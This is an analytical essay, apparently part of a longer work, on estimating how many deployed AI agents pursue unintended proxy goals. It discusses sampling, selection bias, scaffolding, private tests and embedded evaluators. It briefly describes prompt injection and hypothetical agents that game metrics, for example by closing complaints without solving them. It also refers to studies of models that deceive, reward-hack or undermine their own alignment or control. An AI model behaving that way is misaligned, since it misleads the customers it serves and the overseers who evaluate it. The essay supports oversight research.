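| 4 | 0 to 87% | 47% |
| 10 | 0 to 67% | 20% |
| 20 | 0 to 33% | 7% |

Random selection helps more when the population is large. One public directory lists more than 600 products that it describes as agents. If researchers probed 60 out of 600 agents and found no proxy goals, the share of all 600 with proxy goals could still be anywhere from 0 to 90%. If they had chosen the 60 at random, the upper limit would be about 5%.

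Developers choose which products to test, so the tested products may not represent the rest. The four products with published evaluations come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which all train their own models. None of the four is an office platform, although such platforms make up 13 of the 30. A developer may test a product because it is powerful, because the company has a large safety team or because customers ask for evidence. Any of these reasons could be related to whether the product has a proxy goal, and nobody knows in which direction. If more developers volunteered, q would rise, but the products still missing might be the worst ones.

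Refusals can undo the benefit of a random draw. If researchers pick 10 agents at random and the developers of 3 refuse access, the refusals may be related to the goals those agents learned. The possible share of the 10 with proxy goals then spans 30 percentage points, before adding sampling error. Every product in the Index is open to the public, so researchers could test many of them as ordinary customers. But they would have to guess what the training covered, and might choose tests on which the intended and proxy goals lead to the same behavior.

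### Whether silence is evidence

Deployment is arguably itself a test. Customers give agents tasks that the developers never thought of, far more often than any laboratory could. If an agent has worked for a year without a scandal, it seems less likely to have a proxy goal.

A lack of public reports about an agent makes it less likely that the agent has a proxy goal, but how much less depends on whether anyone would have noticed one. Suppose 20% of agents have a proxy goal, and agents without one never cause a public report. If a proxy goal has a 50% chance of leading to a public report within a year, a year without a report lowers the chance that the agent has one from 20% to 11%. If the chance of a report is only 5%, a year without a report lowers it to 19%.

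The chance is probably often low. Staufer and colleagues found that 21 of the 30 products have no documented practice of identifying themselves as AI by default. Six present themselves to websites as ordinary browsers. A website owner who sees strange behaviour from one of these may not know that an agent caused it. Public documents for many of the office platforms also don't make clear whether customers can monitor individual runs.

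Some proxy goals would look like success. If a company's agent closed complaints without solving them, the company would see a high closure rate, and many of the customers would give up. New conditions also help only if the intended and proxy goals would lead to different behavior in them, so even a million complaints that the agent can solve would not show which goal it has.

Eight of the 30 products have known incidents or reported security concerns. Many of the documented problems with browser agents involve *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them. Prompt injection is a serious weakness but not a proxy goal, and incident reports rarely show what goal an agent was pursuing. A lack of reported proxy goals should therefore somewhat lower the estimated chance that a heavily used product has one if its failures are easy to see, but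 should hardly change the estimate for an agent that works out of sight.

### Whether testing three model families is enough

Nearly all the products in the Index depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The main exceptions are products from Chinese developers, who use their own models. Staufer and colleagues suggest that this concentration could simplify evaluation, because evaluators could focus on a handful of models.

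Suppose 24 of the 30 products run on three models, and a product's goal status depends only on its model. Probing the three models would then settle the goal status of all 24. If all three had the intended goal, the possible range for the base rate would narrow from 0–87% to 0–20%.

Staufer and colleagues argue that behaviour important for safety arises from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies as well as from its language model. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer says that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by focusing on the underlying model.

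Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, make the same argument formally. They write deployed behaviour as

B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model, S is the *scaffolding* (the prompts, memory, tools and other software around it) and C is the context, such as its users and the oversight it works under. Testing M alone reveals B only if S and C are fixed or make no difference. In their example, two medical systems use the same model. One answers a question about a drug interaction immediately, while the other has to ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies first. A test of the model cannot distinguish the two systems.

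They also ran an experiment with three leading models and four kinds of scaffolding, collecting 180 transcripts. One kind included an instruction to help users check the model's answers. This raised one model's score for doing so to the maximum but had no measurable effect on another's. The effect depends on the combination, so testing models and scaffolding separately may not be enough. However, the experiment did not measure goals. A prompt can easily request that a model help users check its answers, but a goal learned over a long training run might be harder to change.

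A compromise is to treat a model's result as strong but not conclusive evidence about the products built on it. Suppose all three models have the intended goal, and scaffolding or further training gives a proxy goal to at most 10% of the 24 products built on them. Counting the other 6 products in full, the upper limit for all 30 is (2.4 + 6) / 30 = 28%. If the share could be as high as 50%, the limit is 60%. Nobody has measured that share, and measuring it would require probing some of the finished products as well as their models.

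Products built on the same model are also less independent, as were maze agents with shared ancestors. If the correlation between products on the same model were 0.9, 24 products in three families of eight would provide about as much information as 3.3 independent ones. A proxy goal in one widely used model could therefore raise the base rate by a quarter or more.

### Tests that developers keep private

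Developers almost certainly test more than they publish. A company might withhold a detailed report because it could help competitors or attackers, and the Index would then show "None found" for a product the company had studied for months.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much evidence can remain unpublished. Anthropic gave METR access to internal evidence about how much AI was speeding up its research, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The assessment covered the pace of research rather than proxy goals, but there is no reason to think companies are more open about goals.

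Private tests can make products safer without narrowing the range for anyone outside the company. Suppose the original four products have no proxy goals, and developers probe 20 of the remaining 26 and find only intended goals. If they publish the probes and results, the possible share of the 30 products with proxy goals falls to between 0 and 20%. If they announce only that they have tested the products, the range stays at 0 to 87%, because they could have made the same announcement whatever they found.

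Unpublished results may also differ from published ones, because companies have a reason to withhold bad ones. Casper and colleagues warn that developers could "game" an index through perfunctory or selective disclosure. A public register of planned probes, like the one suggested for experiments, would reduce this problem.

### Products, versions, copies and hours

So far, each product has counted as one agent in the denominator. This is convenient for a directory, but products and trained agents don't match one to one, as the case of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 showed. Claude Code can run any Claude model, and nine of the 30 products let customers choose between models from different companies. Casper and colleagues also gave each system one entry, regardless of release or configuration.

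The base rate can change greatly with the unit counted. Suppose that in one week, a coding product offers four model versions, and only the oldest has a proxy goal. A browser product offers one version, which has a proxy goal, and an office product offers one version, which has the intended goal.

| | Copies started | Hours per copy | Hours of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding product, three newer versions | 800,000 | 1 | 800,000 |
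| Coding product, oldest version (proxy) | 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 |
| Browser product (proxy) | 50,000 | 2 | 100,000 |
| Office product | 50,000 | 20 | 1,000,000 |

The share with a proxy goal is

- 2 of 3 products, or 67%, if one such version is enough to label the product
- 2 of 6 model versions, or 33%
- 150,000 of 1,000,000 copies, or 15%
- 200,000 of 2,000,000 hours, or 10%.

A buyer choosing between products might want the first figure, although it would misrepresent the newer versions of the coding product. Model versions are the best unit for studying what training produces, because they are the closest to trained agents. The number of copies shows how many separate places a proxy goal could cause trouble in, and the number of hours shows how much of the work it could affect. But copies shouldn't be counted as sample size, because a million copies of one model have the same weights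 and so provide evidence about only one trained agent.

The choice of unit also affects what share of agents counts as probed, and so how wide the range is. If the four products with published evaluations accounted for 80% of all hours of use, and none had a proxy goal, the base rate by hours would be between 0 and 20%. If they accounted for only 5%, the range would be 0 to 95%. The Index records searches and GitHub stars, which measure interest rather than use, so it can't show which share is closer to the truth.

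Counting by version usually makes coverage look worse. If a product runs on four models in a year and the developer probes one, the product counts as probed but three of its four versions do not. The entry for Claude Code relies on tests of Opus 4.5, but by September 2026 Anthropic had released Opus 5.5.

### What embedded evaluators could add

In autumn 2026, two of the largest developers started to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR was receiving access similar to an employee's. METR will publish its assessments. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems.

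OpenAI followed on 16 November with a pilot involving four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Two of these projects bear directly on goal status:

- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that they will study whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or control. They will look at whether training encourages this, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it.
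- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the aim as finding out how well they capture behaviour such as deception, manipulation and *reward hacking*, which means earning reward in ways the designers did not intend.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he would grant. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot and the choice of partners but agrees that the pilot falls short of the pledge.

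Inside access could help in ways that more outside testing could not. Evaluators who can see what training covered can design off-distribution probes much more easily, and they can report private probes that already exist. A review like Transluce's could help estimate how sensitive a company's tests are.

The immediate effect on the Index would be modest. If evaluators at the two companies probed six of the 30 products and found no proxy goals, the range would be 0 to 80%, compared with 0 to 87% for four products. The range could narrow much more if products were weighted by hours of use. If those six products accounted for 70% of use, it would be 0 to 30%.

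Access could also enlarge the denominator by adding agents that companies use only internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint shortly before release isn't enough, because some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is using a model internally. Suppose a company has released 5 agents and uses another 45 only internally. If evaluators have probed only the 5, they have covered every released agent but 10% of the total. Including the internal agents would lower the coverage figure by making the count more complete, with no loss of safety.

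Embedded evaluators are also well placed to probe a random sample of a company's agents. They could draw the sample from a complete list of the agents trained in a year and publish the number with each goal status, even if they had to redact the details. If they drew 30 out of 200 and found no proxy goals, the 95% upper limit on the share of that company's agents with proxy goals would be about 9%, provided that the probes missed nothing. The result would not narrow the range for any other company's agents.
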